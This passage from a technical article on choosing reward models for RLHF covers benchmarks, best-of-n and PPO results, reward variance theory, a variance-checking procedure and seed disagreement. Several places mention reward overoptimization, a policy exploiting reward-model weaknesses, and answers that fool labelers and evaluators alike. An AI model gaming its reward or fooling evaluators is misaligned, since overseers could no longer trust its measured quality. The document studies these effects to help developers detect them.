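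In the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led with 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%) acting as judges. Both judges are now old models, so the ranking is less informative than the differences between domains. The Skywork model scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but 66.3% on precise instructions, and Gemini beat it on mathematics by 89.8% to 77.6%.

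### The same reward models in best-of-n and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Each of 113 reward models then picked the best answer to each prompt. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on the seven tests was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

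That figure may not hold for stronger policies. Malik and colleagues also tried generating the answers with stronger models, but too many of the 16 answers were correct, so the reward models had few wrong ones to rule out.

They used PPO to train the same starting policy against each of 17 reward models, then averaged each trained policy's scores on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1 before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. The best-of-16 and PPO columns below use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

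| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained only on other prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three made deliberately poor with reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

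The nine matched reward models trained almost equally good policies, although their benchmark scores differed by nearly 19 points. The three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking among the policy's answers. Yet they raised the policy's score by only 1.5 points on average, compared with 6.0 for the matched models. The gap persisted when Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty.

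Their published scores also show that a single correlation can be misleading. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. Without the three deliberately poor models, which no developer would choose, it is −0.72, while the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is still 0.65. The negative correlation comes mostly from the mismatched models. Among the nine matched models, it is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

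The mismatch was also milder than it sounds, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both start from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in later training. Reward models from different families might do even worse. Malik and colleagues did not test any, because PPO is awkward to run when the policy and the reward model tokenize text differently.

Malik and colleagues don't establish why the mismatch matters. One possible reason is that a reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers written by its own base model, a tendency they measured on 977 prompts. PPO might then have rewarded the policy partly for sounding like Llama Instruct. The matched models' near-identical results also need some caution, because they reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs. This hides any difference in how soon the policies began to overoptimize.

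Switching to another benchmark would not have helped. The same 17 models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with their scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and two other tests, and the mismatched models did well on nearly all of them.

### Which base model to build on

Developers who train their own reward model have to pick a language model to start from. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) compared 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters as starting points, training each on the same small preference datasets. In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models. Replacing Llama with the best alternative of similar size raised the RewardBench score by a relative 3% to 14%, and the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families improved it most consistently.

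Trying 40 models took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a way to predict which ones would make the best reward models. Scores on several standard language-model benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with reward-model accuracy, but the few models that scored highest on a benchmark often did not make the best reward models. A formula combining four benchmark scores with the number of parameters was better at identifying the top 5 to 10.

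They also compared reward models built from different training stages of one model. The reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B without further training scored 72.9 on RewardBench. The one built from the Tulu 3 version after supervised fine-tuning scored 84.2, but those built from the later versions, after preference training and reinforcement learning, scored 81.6 and 80.2. Malik and colleagues also found that fine-tuning helped, but they found no later decline, with corresponding scores of 64.9, 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2.

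Ahrabian and colleagues measured only benchmark accuracy and trained no policies, so their advice to look beyond Llama is most useful for best-of-n. For PPO, the results from RewardBench 2 suggest building the reward model from the policy's own model family, even if another family scores higher. Malik and colleagues recommend training a model from that family with the data and training settings of a leading reward model, instead of using the leading reward model directly.

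### Which metrics predicted human votes

The tests so far scored policies on academic tasks, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They chose nine popular reward models, most of them high on the RewardBench leaderboard, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each reward model's scores to pick preferred and rejected answers, then trained a copy of Llama with DPO on each resulting dataset. They put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed models, and collected 12,190 votes.

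The trained policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on the site's rating scale, compared with 1178 for the untrained policy. The best policy would therefore beat the untrained one about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models gave no improvement, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored 93.8% on RewardBench. Among these nine, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

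Frick and colleagues then looked for measurements that would have predicted the votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has 16,038 earlier human votes on responses from 20 language models. It also has 2,555 problems with checkable answers, with 32 sampled responses to each. They calculated 12 metrics on this data. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, and the highest correlation with the final ratings was 0.77. Accuracy on the checkable problems was somewhat less predictive, and mathematics was the most useful single subject.

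Spearman correlation, which here measures how well a reward model orders the 20 language models overall, predicted almost nothing. A reward model can rank language models well on average and still be poor at choosing between two particular answers, which is what training requires. On hard prompts, for example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of the 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, but it picked the answer people preferred in only 57% of pairs. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the work, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing models.

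A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues put the scores for each category, such as coding or mathematics, on a common scale, then summarized them by a low, middle or high value. Low values worked best, raising the correlation to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any category. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites similar evidence as a reason to design leaderboards for finding failures.

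Nine reward models are too few to estimate these numbers precisely. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many metrics after seeing the results inflates the figure. DPO also trained the policy on a fixed set of answers, so the reward models never scored the new answers the policy learned to produce during training.

### Experiments that vary accuracy deliberately

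Published reward models differ in many ways at once. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) isolated accuracy by training ten reward models from the same base, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the imperfect model's accuracy with the share of the possible gain that its policy achieved (the floor-and-ceiling measure, with the untrained policy as the floor).

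More accurate reward models generally gave better policies, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Policies trained against equally accurate reward models could still differ widely in quality. The difference between the two methods was largest for mathematics, where accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated with mathematics results at 0.61 under best-of-n and only 0.15 under PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that in PPO, training on one kind of prompt affects the policy's answers to others.

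They also tested whether it helps to measure accuracy on the policy's own answers. This raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, which is within the noise, and lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. But all ten reward models had the same base as the policy, so the experiment didn't test the kind of mismatch that did the most damage in Malik and colleagues' runs.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claiming that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. Each reward model judged relevance, factuality or completeness. Accuracy varied with how long the reward models had trained, from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came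 from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

The evidence for this paradox is weak. Three other reward models scored the trained policies, and their accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71% were barely above those of the best models under test. A policy could therefore score well by matching the scoring model's errors. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. They add that the best reward models for relevance gave higher rewards that varied more from step to step during training, while the best ones for factuality gave rewards that varied less. This variation is different from reward variance within a prompt. The experiments show that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best policy, but they are not a reason to prefer a less accurate one.

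### Why accuracy is a better guide to best-of-n

If a reward model's errors were pure noise, accuracy would be enough to predict how it behaves under optimization. Wen and colleagues consider this case under the assumptions that Gao and colleagues used for the selection effect, where an answer's expected gold reward is a fixed fraction $q$ of its score. They calculate the matching accuracy numerically, but it has a simple form:

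$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{q}.$$

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to $q=0.35$, 80% to 0.65 and 90% to 0.90. So at 80% accuracy, about two-thirds of any rise in the score would be real, and more accurate models would always be better. Wen and colleagues' reward models did not all follow this curve. At similar accuracies, some best-of-n runs kept their gains as $n$ grew while others lost gold reward, so where a reward model made errors mattered as well as how many it made.

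Training is more sensitive than best-of-n to rare, large errors in the reward model. Suppose a policy gives a worthless answer once in 1,000 tries. The reward model ranks all the other answers correctly and scores them close to 0, but it gives the worthless one a 5. Only 0.2% of pairs sampled from the policy include the worthless answer, so on-policy accuracy is about 99.8%. Best-of-16 returns the worthless answer only if it appears among the 16 samples, which happens 1.6% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, however, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies that answer's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the trained policy gives it about 96% of the time. PPO may stop well short of that solution, but every time it samples the worthless answer, it makes that answer more likely.

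Best-of-n limits the damage because the policy stays fixed. The reward model always ranks answers like those a developer can sample and test in advance, and for $n=16$ the KL divergence from the original policy cannot exceed 1.84. Training changes the policy, so the reward model has to score answers that did not exist when the developer measured its accuracy. Razin and colleagues also prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly if its scores are too close together.

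### A selection procedure

A sensible way to choose a reward model is to start with tests that need few resources and eliminate most candidates, then run the more demanding tests only on those that remain.

The benchmark is the easiest test to run. The developer should compare scores in the domains that matter for the task and look at each candidate's weakest domain as well as its average. Small differences between scores are weak evidence. RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts on precise instructions, so a score of 40% there has a standard error of about 4 points, and the batch size used in the evaluation can also shift a score. For training a policy, the shortlist should favour reward models from the same model family as the policy whose training prompts resemble those planned for RLHF. For best-of-n, model family matters less, and the benchmark may be nearly enough.

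The developer then measures on-policy accuracy by sampling several answers from the policy for each prompt planned for training and having people or a checker decide which are better. Frick and colleagues dropped most problems on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, since these barely test a reward model's ability to choose. For PPO, Wen and colleagues found that pairs of a very good answer and a middling one were the most informative, probably because training moves the policy towards very good answers. With 500 independent pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

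On-policy accuracy is more useful for ruling out reward models than for choosing the best one. A reward model that can't rank the policy's current answers is unlikely to improve the policy. But in Malik and colleagues' experiment, the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the starting policy's answers, and training the policy with them still gave poor results.

Only training can reveal that problem, so the last step is a short run with each of the two or three remaining candidates. As in the floor-and-ceiling test, only the reward should change between runs. The runs should use the algorithm planned for the full run, since a reward model that works for DPO may not work for PPO. The developer compares the policies on a measure that none of the reward models supplied, and saves checkpoints to look for overoptimization. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement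 Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that such trials are noisy and depend on the choice of algorithm and settings, so a narrow win should be repeated with other seeds. It also points out that human approval often serves as both the training signal and the test, so an answer that fools the labelers can fool the evaluators too. A short run may also end before overoptimization begins, so the developer must keep checking quality during the full run.

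## Checking that the reward model separates the policy's own answers

Before starting even a short training run, a developer can sample answers from the policy and check how far apart the reward model scores them. Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance slows training, and their small RLHF runs support this. Very low variance is therefore a good reason to doubt a reward model, although high variance does not show that one can be trusted.

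### The lower bound on training time

For a policy $\pi$, a prompt $x$ and a reward model $r$, the reward variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Bigl[\bigl(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr],\qquad \bar r(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)].$$

Let $V_0$ be the reward variance of the untrained policy, averaged over the training prompts, with all scores between −1 and 1. Razin and colleagues prove that the time $t_\gamma$ needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by $\gamma$ satisfies

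$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\frac{1}{V_0^{1/3}}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, $J$ is the greatest sensitivity of the policy's next-token scores to its parameters during training, and $C$ depends on $\gamma$ and the KL coefficient. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the training reward, because it limits how fast the policy itself can change.

The minimum training time grows fairly slowly as reward variance falls, because of the cube root. Cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies the minimum by only 10, although the actual time may grow faster. The minimum is also far too low to predict the number of training steps, since $8L^2$ is about 2.1 million for answers of up to 512 tokens. The theorem does show that training time grows without limit as reward variance approaches zero, whatever the reward model's accuracy.

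### Why the gradient starts small and stays small

The proof builds on *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which showed that the gradient for a prompt with reward variance $V$ has length at most $6LJ\,V^{1/3}$, even if the policy's answers are far from the best possible.

The bound follows from splitting the answers into those that score within a threshold $c$ of the mean and those that score further away. The gradient depends only on differences between scores, so the first group contributes at most $2LJc$. Answers in the second group may have extreme scores, but by Chebyshev's inequality their total probability is at most $V/c^2$, which limits their contribution to $4LJV/c^2$. Setting $c=V^{1/3}$ makes the two limits $2LJV^{1/3}$ and $4LJV^{1/3}$, which add up to the bound. The same bound holds for PPO at the start of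 each iteration.

A small initial gradient would do little harm if it grew quickly once training began. The 2025 proof rules this out. Reward variance can change only as the policy moves, and the policy moves slowly when the gradient is small. If $V$ now stands for the average variance of the score minus the KL penalty, which equals $V_0$ at the start, then

$$\frac{dV}{dt}\le 24L^2J^2\,V^{4/3}.$$

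One factor of $V$ limits how much the variance changes for a given movement of the policy, and the remaining $V^{1/3}$ limits how fast the policy moves. The variance's rate of change therefore shrinks along with the gradient. Solving the inequality gives an upper bound on $V$ that stays finite until $t=1/(8L^2J^2V_0^{1/3})$, and the cube root in the theorem comes from this time.

### A policy with two answers

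Suppose a policy can give only two answers, a good one with probability $p$ and a bad one otherwise, and the reward model scores the good answer $d$ points higher. The probability $p$ is the sigmoid of a single number, the logit. The gradient of the expected score with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)d$, and the reward variance is $p(1-p)d^2$. The last column below gives the time needed to raise $p$ to 0.9 with exact gradients and very small steps.

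| $p$ | $d$ | Gradient | Reward variance | Time to reach $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 133 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 121 |

The two slow cases take about the same time for different reasons. When $p=0.5$ and $d=0.1$, the reward model barely separates two answers that the policy gives equally often. Multiplying its scores by 10 fully removes the slowdown, because it produces the case in the first row.

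When $p=0.01$, the reward model separates the answers well, but the policy hardly ever gives the good one. Larger scores would also speed up this idealized run, but real training has to estimate the gradient from samples. If the algorithm samples two answers per prompt, it gets one of each kind only 2% of the time. Larger scores make the updates from those pairs larger, but in the other 98% of cases the two scores are equal, so both advantages are zero at any scale.

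Supervised fine-tuning on the good answer avoids this problem because its gradient is $1-p$, or 0.99, a hundred times the policy gradient. Razin, Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with GPT-2 and T5, two older language models, on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had near-zero reward variance and poor average rewards, and reinforcement learning did little to improve those rewards. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning fixed this, while raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and rewarding more varied output did not. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

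Small gaps are also harder to fix in practice than in the example. The usual optimizer, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying every score by 10 has little effect beyond weakening the KL penalty. Prompts with small gaps still contribute little to the update compared with prompts with large gaps. Rescaling also increases the sampling noise in the gradient. When Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments, the trends did not change.

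The table also shows that reward variance is an imperfect measure of training speed, since the last case has four times the reward variance of the second but a smaller gradient. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a basic policy-gradient step is at least proportional to the reward variance. In the two-answer example, a small step of size $\eta$ improves the expected score by $\eta\,p(1-p)$ times the reward variance. The factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny when the good answer is rare, so the guarantee is weakest when the policy has the most to learn.

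### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training raises the gold reward arbitrarily slowly. This model ranks all answers correctly, but its scores lie in a narrow band. They compare it with a reward model that gives one excellent answer a score of 1 and all other answers scores near 0, ranked in reverse order of quality. With 1,000 possible answers, this model ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Yet training with it raises the gold reward in a time roughly proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the starting probability of the excellent answer.

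The contrast is deliberately extreme, and the "inaccurate" model still ranks an excellent answer first, which matters most. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. It implies that no level of accuracy guarantees fast training, not that accuracy is useless.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Suppose a problem has two correct proofs, one short and one long. One reward model gives a high score only to the short proof, and another only to the long one. A policy that often writes the short proof and almost never the long one learns quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. The result is reversed for a policy that often writes the long proof and almost never the short one. In the formal version, both policies have the same average gold reward, so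 the difference isn't due to one policy being better. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy therefore can't rank them correctly for both policies.

These two results assume a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every answer to every prompt. Unlike a real language model, such a policy can't generalize from one answer to similar ones. The bound on training time covers ordinary language models, but its constant includes the sensitivity $J$, which could in theory grow during training and offset low reward variance. All the theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. They prove that some accurate reward models train a policy slowly, but finding out how common such models are takes experiments.

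### Training reward models on the policy's own answers

Razin and colleagues needed reward models that differed in both variance and accuracy. Their initial policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. They used ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the gold reward to label about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. From these they trained five reward models, the first only on pairs of answers sampled from the policy. For the other four, they replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of those pairs with pairs from the dataset, written by other language models.

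A sixth reward model is the gold reward with its scores on half of the prompts multiplied by 0.001. This keeps the ranking perfect but almost removes the spread in scores on those prompts.

To compare the reward models fairly, they sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts, then shifted and scaled each model's 5,000 scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On this scale, the average reward variance is roughly the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, and the rest comes from differences between prompts.

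| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

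Training reward models on the policy's own answers doubled the reward variance and raised on-policy accuracy by 7 points. A benchmark built from other models' answers would have ranked the reward models almost in reverse. The 75% mixture looks like the best compromise, since it kept nearly all the gain and lost far less accuracy on other models' answers. However, a developer who changes the policy needs new labels.

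The benefit depends on how far the policy's answers differ from those in the dataset. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B, they first fine-tuned the policy on UltraFeedback's preferred answers. All five mixtures then gave similar reward variance, between 0.685 and 0.755, but on-policy accuracy still rose from 56.7% to 70.2%.

### What happened in training

Razin and colleagues trained the policy with RLOO on another 8,284 prompts, sampling two answers per prompt each time and repeating the training three times with each reward model. The compressed gold reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model worked better than the gold reward. With longer training, policies trained with learned reward models stopped improving in gold reward sooner, and some began to get worse. Policies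 trained with accurate reward models reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

The researchers then measured how well each property of the reward models predicted the gain after one epoch, and repeated the experiment in four variants with Pythia-1B. The table gives Pearson correlations across the six reward models. The last column uses the average of reward variance and accuracy as the predictor, with accuracy measured on both kinds of answers.

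| Experiment | Reward variance and training-reward gain | Reward variance and gold-reward gain | On-policy accuracy and gold-reward gain | Variance–accuracy average and gold-reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, scores normalized differently in training | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
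| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Reward variance predicted the gain in the training reward well, partly because a reward model with widely spread scores leaves more room for its own score to rise. The gold reward is a fairer test, and the headline correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward is the highest from five experiments. It is based on only six reward models, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. In the other four experiments, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.41.

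The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy. Among the five trained reward models for Pythia-2.8B, reward variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation above 0.99. The evidence that variance matters separately therefore comes from the compressed gold reward, which gives almost no signal on half of the prompts. This reward is a valid example of the theorem, but few developers would encounter a reward model like it.

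The runs were also short. An epoch here covers only half of the training prompts, so the correlations describe the very beginning of training, before overoptimization has much effect. ArmoRM replaces human judgement throughout.

### Why variance and accuracy belong together

Errors can increase reward variance as easily as real differences in quality can. A reward model that scored each answer 0 or 1 by coin flip would have high variance, but the policy would learn nothing from it. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, all five learned reward models had higher variance than the gold reward they were imitating, so high variance is not evidence that differences in reward reflect real differences in quality.

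The exact solution to the RLHF objective shows how spread and correctness combine. When the KL coefficient $\beta$ is large, so that the policy moves only a little, the expected gold reward $g$ on a prompt changes by about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,g)}{\beta}=\frac{\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_g}{\beta},$$

where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations of the score and the gold reward over the policy's answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. A reward model with no spread ($\sigma_r=0$) and one whose scores are unrelated to quality ($\rho=0$) are equally useless. This explains why the combined measure predicted the gold reward better than variance alone in every experiment, though a plain average of the two has no theoretical basis.

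In the earlier example of three training runs and four answers, runs 1 and 3 had the same reward variance. If run 1's scores are the gold reward, run 3's scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with it. Training on run 3's scores would at first raise the gold reward a fifth as fast as training on run 1's. Further training would lower it below its starting level, as that example showed. The formula describes only the first small movement, so it can't be used to predict overoptimization.

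### Published reward models on different policies

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four published reward models, chosen for their very different RewardBench scores. Each cell in the table below gives the reward variance, the on-policy accuracy and the gain in gold reward after two epochs of RLOO.

| Reward model (RewardBench score) | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
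|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | 0.528 / 70.0% / 0.148 | 0.562 / 73.7% / 0.278 | 0.323 / 75.8% / **0.124** |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | 0.405 / 70.0% / **0.176** | 0.500 / 71.6% / 0.280 | 0.261 / 73.1% / 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | 0.544 / 70.5% / 0.173 | 0.600 / 73.7% / **0.320** | 0.299 / 75.1% / 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | 0.549 / 63.9% / 0.108 | 0.644 / 67.6% / 0.274 | 0.336 / 64.7% / 0.101 |

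RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it never produced the largest gain in gold reward, probably because of its low accuracy. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance for every policy, yet it was the best choice for Pythia-1B, narrowly ahead of RM-Tulu-V2-8B.

The results also depended on the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best reward model for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and the worst for the instruction-tuned version. All four reward models had about half as much variance on the instruction-tuned version, probably because its developers had already trained it on preferences and its answers are more alike.

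Other runs weaken the case for choosing a different reward model for each policy. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest average gain for each of three policies of about 3 billion parameters, though for one of them its lead was within the noise. When the researchers repeated the 1B runs with GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on the fine-tuned Llama.

These results also support choosing a reward model by on-policy accuracy more than the first experiment did. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies but was never the best reward model. Choosing by on-policy accuracy would have found the best reward model, or one within noise of the best, for four of the six. On the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B the best reward model tied with another, and on Pythia-2.8B the most accurate reward model was clearly the wrong choice. But all four reward models had moderate variance, so the comparison includes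 no case as bad as the compressed gold reward. Reward variance therefore seems more useful for eliminating candidates than for ranking the rest.

### What later work adds

Some later papers treat reward variance as more important than these experiments justify. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) summarizes the result as showing that variance matters more than accuracy, but RM-Gemma-2B is a clear counterexample.

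Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) try to raise the variance directly in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*. For each group of sampled answers, their method finds new scores with the largest possible variance that keep the same mean and stay within the same limits, without reversing the order of any answers. This pushes most scores to the top or bottom of the allowed range, leaving at most one level in between. If four equally likely answers score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the range is −1 to 2, the new scores are 2, 2, −1 and −1. The reward variance rises from 1.25 to 2.25, but the scores no longer distinguish the best answer from the second best. Yang and colleagues report that the method makes GRPO training significantly more efficient, but the adjustment adds no information about which answers are good.

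Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, training four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each, again using RLOO, UltraFeedback and ArmoRM. No version of accuracy they tried had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the gain in gold reward, and some correlations were negative. Four of the five authors also worked on the 2025 paper, so this is not an independent replication.

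Their theory also shows a weakness in measuring reward variance only at the start of training. Policy gradient most increases the probability of answers that are both better than average and already common, so a common, mediocre answer can gain probability instead of a rare, excellent one. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer worth 1 with probability 1%, a mediocre one worth 0.8 with probability 20%, and bad ones worth −1 the rest of the time. The reward variance is high, at 0.54, mostly because the mediocre answer is much better than the bad ones. If training moves the policy to 99% mediocre and 1% excellent, the variance falls to 0.0004 and progress nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay learning the excellent answer for an arbitrarily long time. Some reward model errors can therefore help training, because wrongly giving the mediocre answer a low score would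 avoid this delay.

The same effect can make partial credit harmful, although credit for correct steps seemed to help slightly on hard problems in the mathematics experiment described earlier. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions in the same answer and gave half a point for each. When the policy already followed one instruction much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that followed both instructions could teach both, but the policy has to produce such an answer occasionally, since otherwise every reward is zero.

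They also propose a looser version of accuracy that ignores a ranking error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, because training would not make that answer more likely. This measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but it was still a weak predictor.

### Running the check

The procedure that Razin and colleagues used is practical for most developers. It needs about 5,000 sampled answers, roughly a tenth as many as one of their full training runs, and doesn't update the policy.

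1. Sample ten answers to each of 500 training prompts, using the policy that training will start from and the same sampling temperature.
2. Score all the answers with each candidate reward model, then shift and scale each model's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Calculate the variance of the ten scores for each prompt. Record both the average and the share of prompts where the variance is close to zero.
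4. Calculate on-policy accuracy on pairs of the same answers.

The scaling in the second step is flawed because a reward model's scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which changes the overall standard deviation but not RLOO's advantages. Suppose a reward model has an average variance of 1 within prompts, and its prompt means also have a variance of 1. Its normalized reward variance is 0.5. If different constants raised the variance of the prompt means to 3, the normalized variance would fall to 0.25, even though the gaps between answers to the same prompt would not change. A safer scale is the reward model's typical spread within prompts on a fixed set of answers from several other language models. Dividing by the spread on the policy's own answers would not work, because every reward model would then have an average variance of 1.

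No experiment has established a threshold for acceptable reward variance, so the check works best for comparing candidate reward models. A developer can drop any model whose variance is far below the others', then prefer higher on-policy accuracy among the rest. The share of prompts with almost no variance matters as much as the average, because a few prompts with widely spread scores can raise the average even when the policy learns nothing from many others.

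When a prompt has low variance, the developer should read some of the answers before concluding that the reward model is the problem. If the answers are all good and people see no real difference between them, the policy has little left to learn from the prompt, and the developer can drop it. If the answers are all similarly bad, a short phase of supervised fine-tuning on a few demonstrations is more likely to help than a new reward model. But if people see clear differences that the scores don't reflect, the problem is the reward model, and the best-supported remedy is to train it on labelled pairs of the policy's own answers. Because the policy's answers change during training, the developer should repeat the check at later checkpoints.

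## Measuring how far reward models trained with different seeds disagree

Even if a reward model separates the policy's answers well, some of its rankings may depend on its random seed. A developer can find out how many by training the same reward model several times with different seeds and comparing the rankings. In experiments so far, the copies have had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons but have often given different answers the highest score. The effect on the trained policy is harder to measure because many experiments also changed the seed of the reinforcement learning run.

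### The measurement

The reward models should share their data, settings and base model, and differ only in seed. Each one scores the same $m$ answers to every test prompt. Because scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, the developer subtracts each model's own mean for the prompt:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y_i)=r_k(x,y_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_k(x,y_j),$$

where $k$ numbers the reward models. Let $V$ be the reward variance, averaged over models and prompts, and let $D$ be the variance of an answer's centred score across models, averaged over answers and prompts. If the models all have the same reward variance, the average correlation between two of them is

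$$\rho = 1-\frac{D}{V}.$$

In the earlier example of three training runs and four answers, $V$ is 1.25 and $D$ is 0.67 (dividing by the number of runs minus one), so $\rho$ is 0.47. More than half of the spread between answers came from disagreement between seeds. $D$ is hard to interpret without $V$, since a $D$ of 4 is 1% of $V$ if $V$ is 400 but 80% if $V$ is 5.

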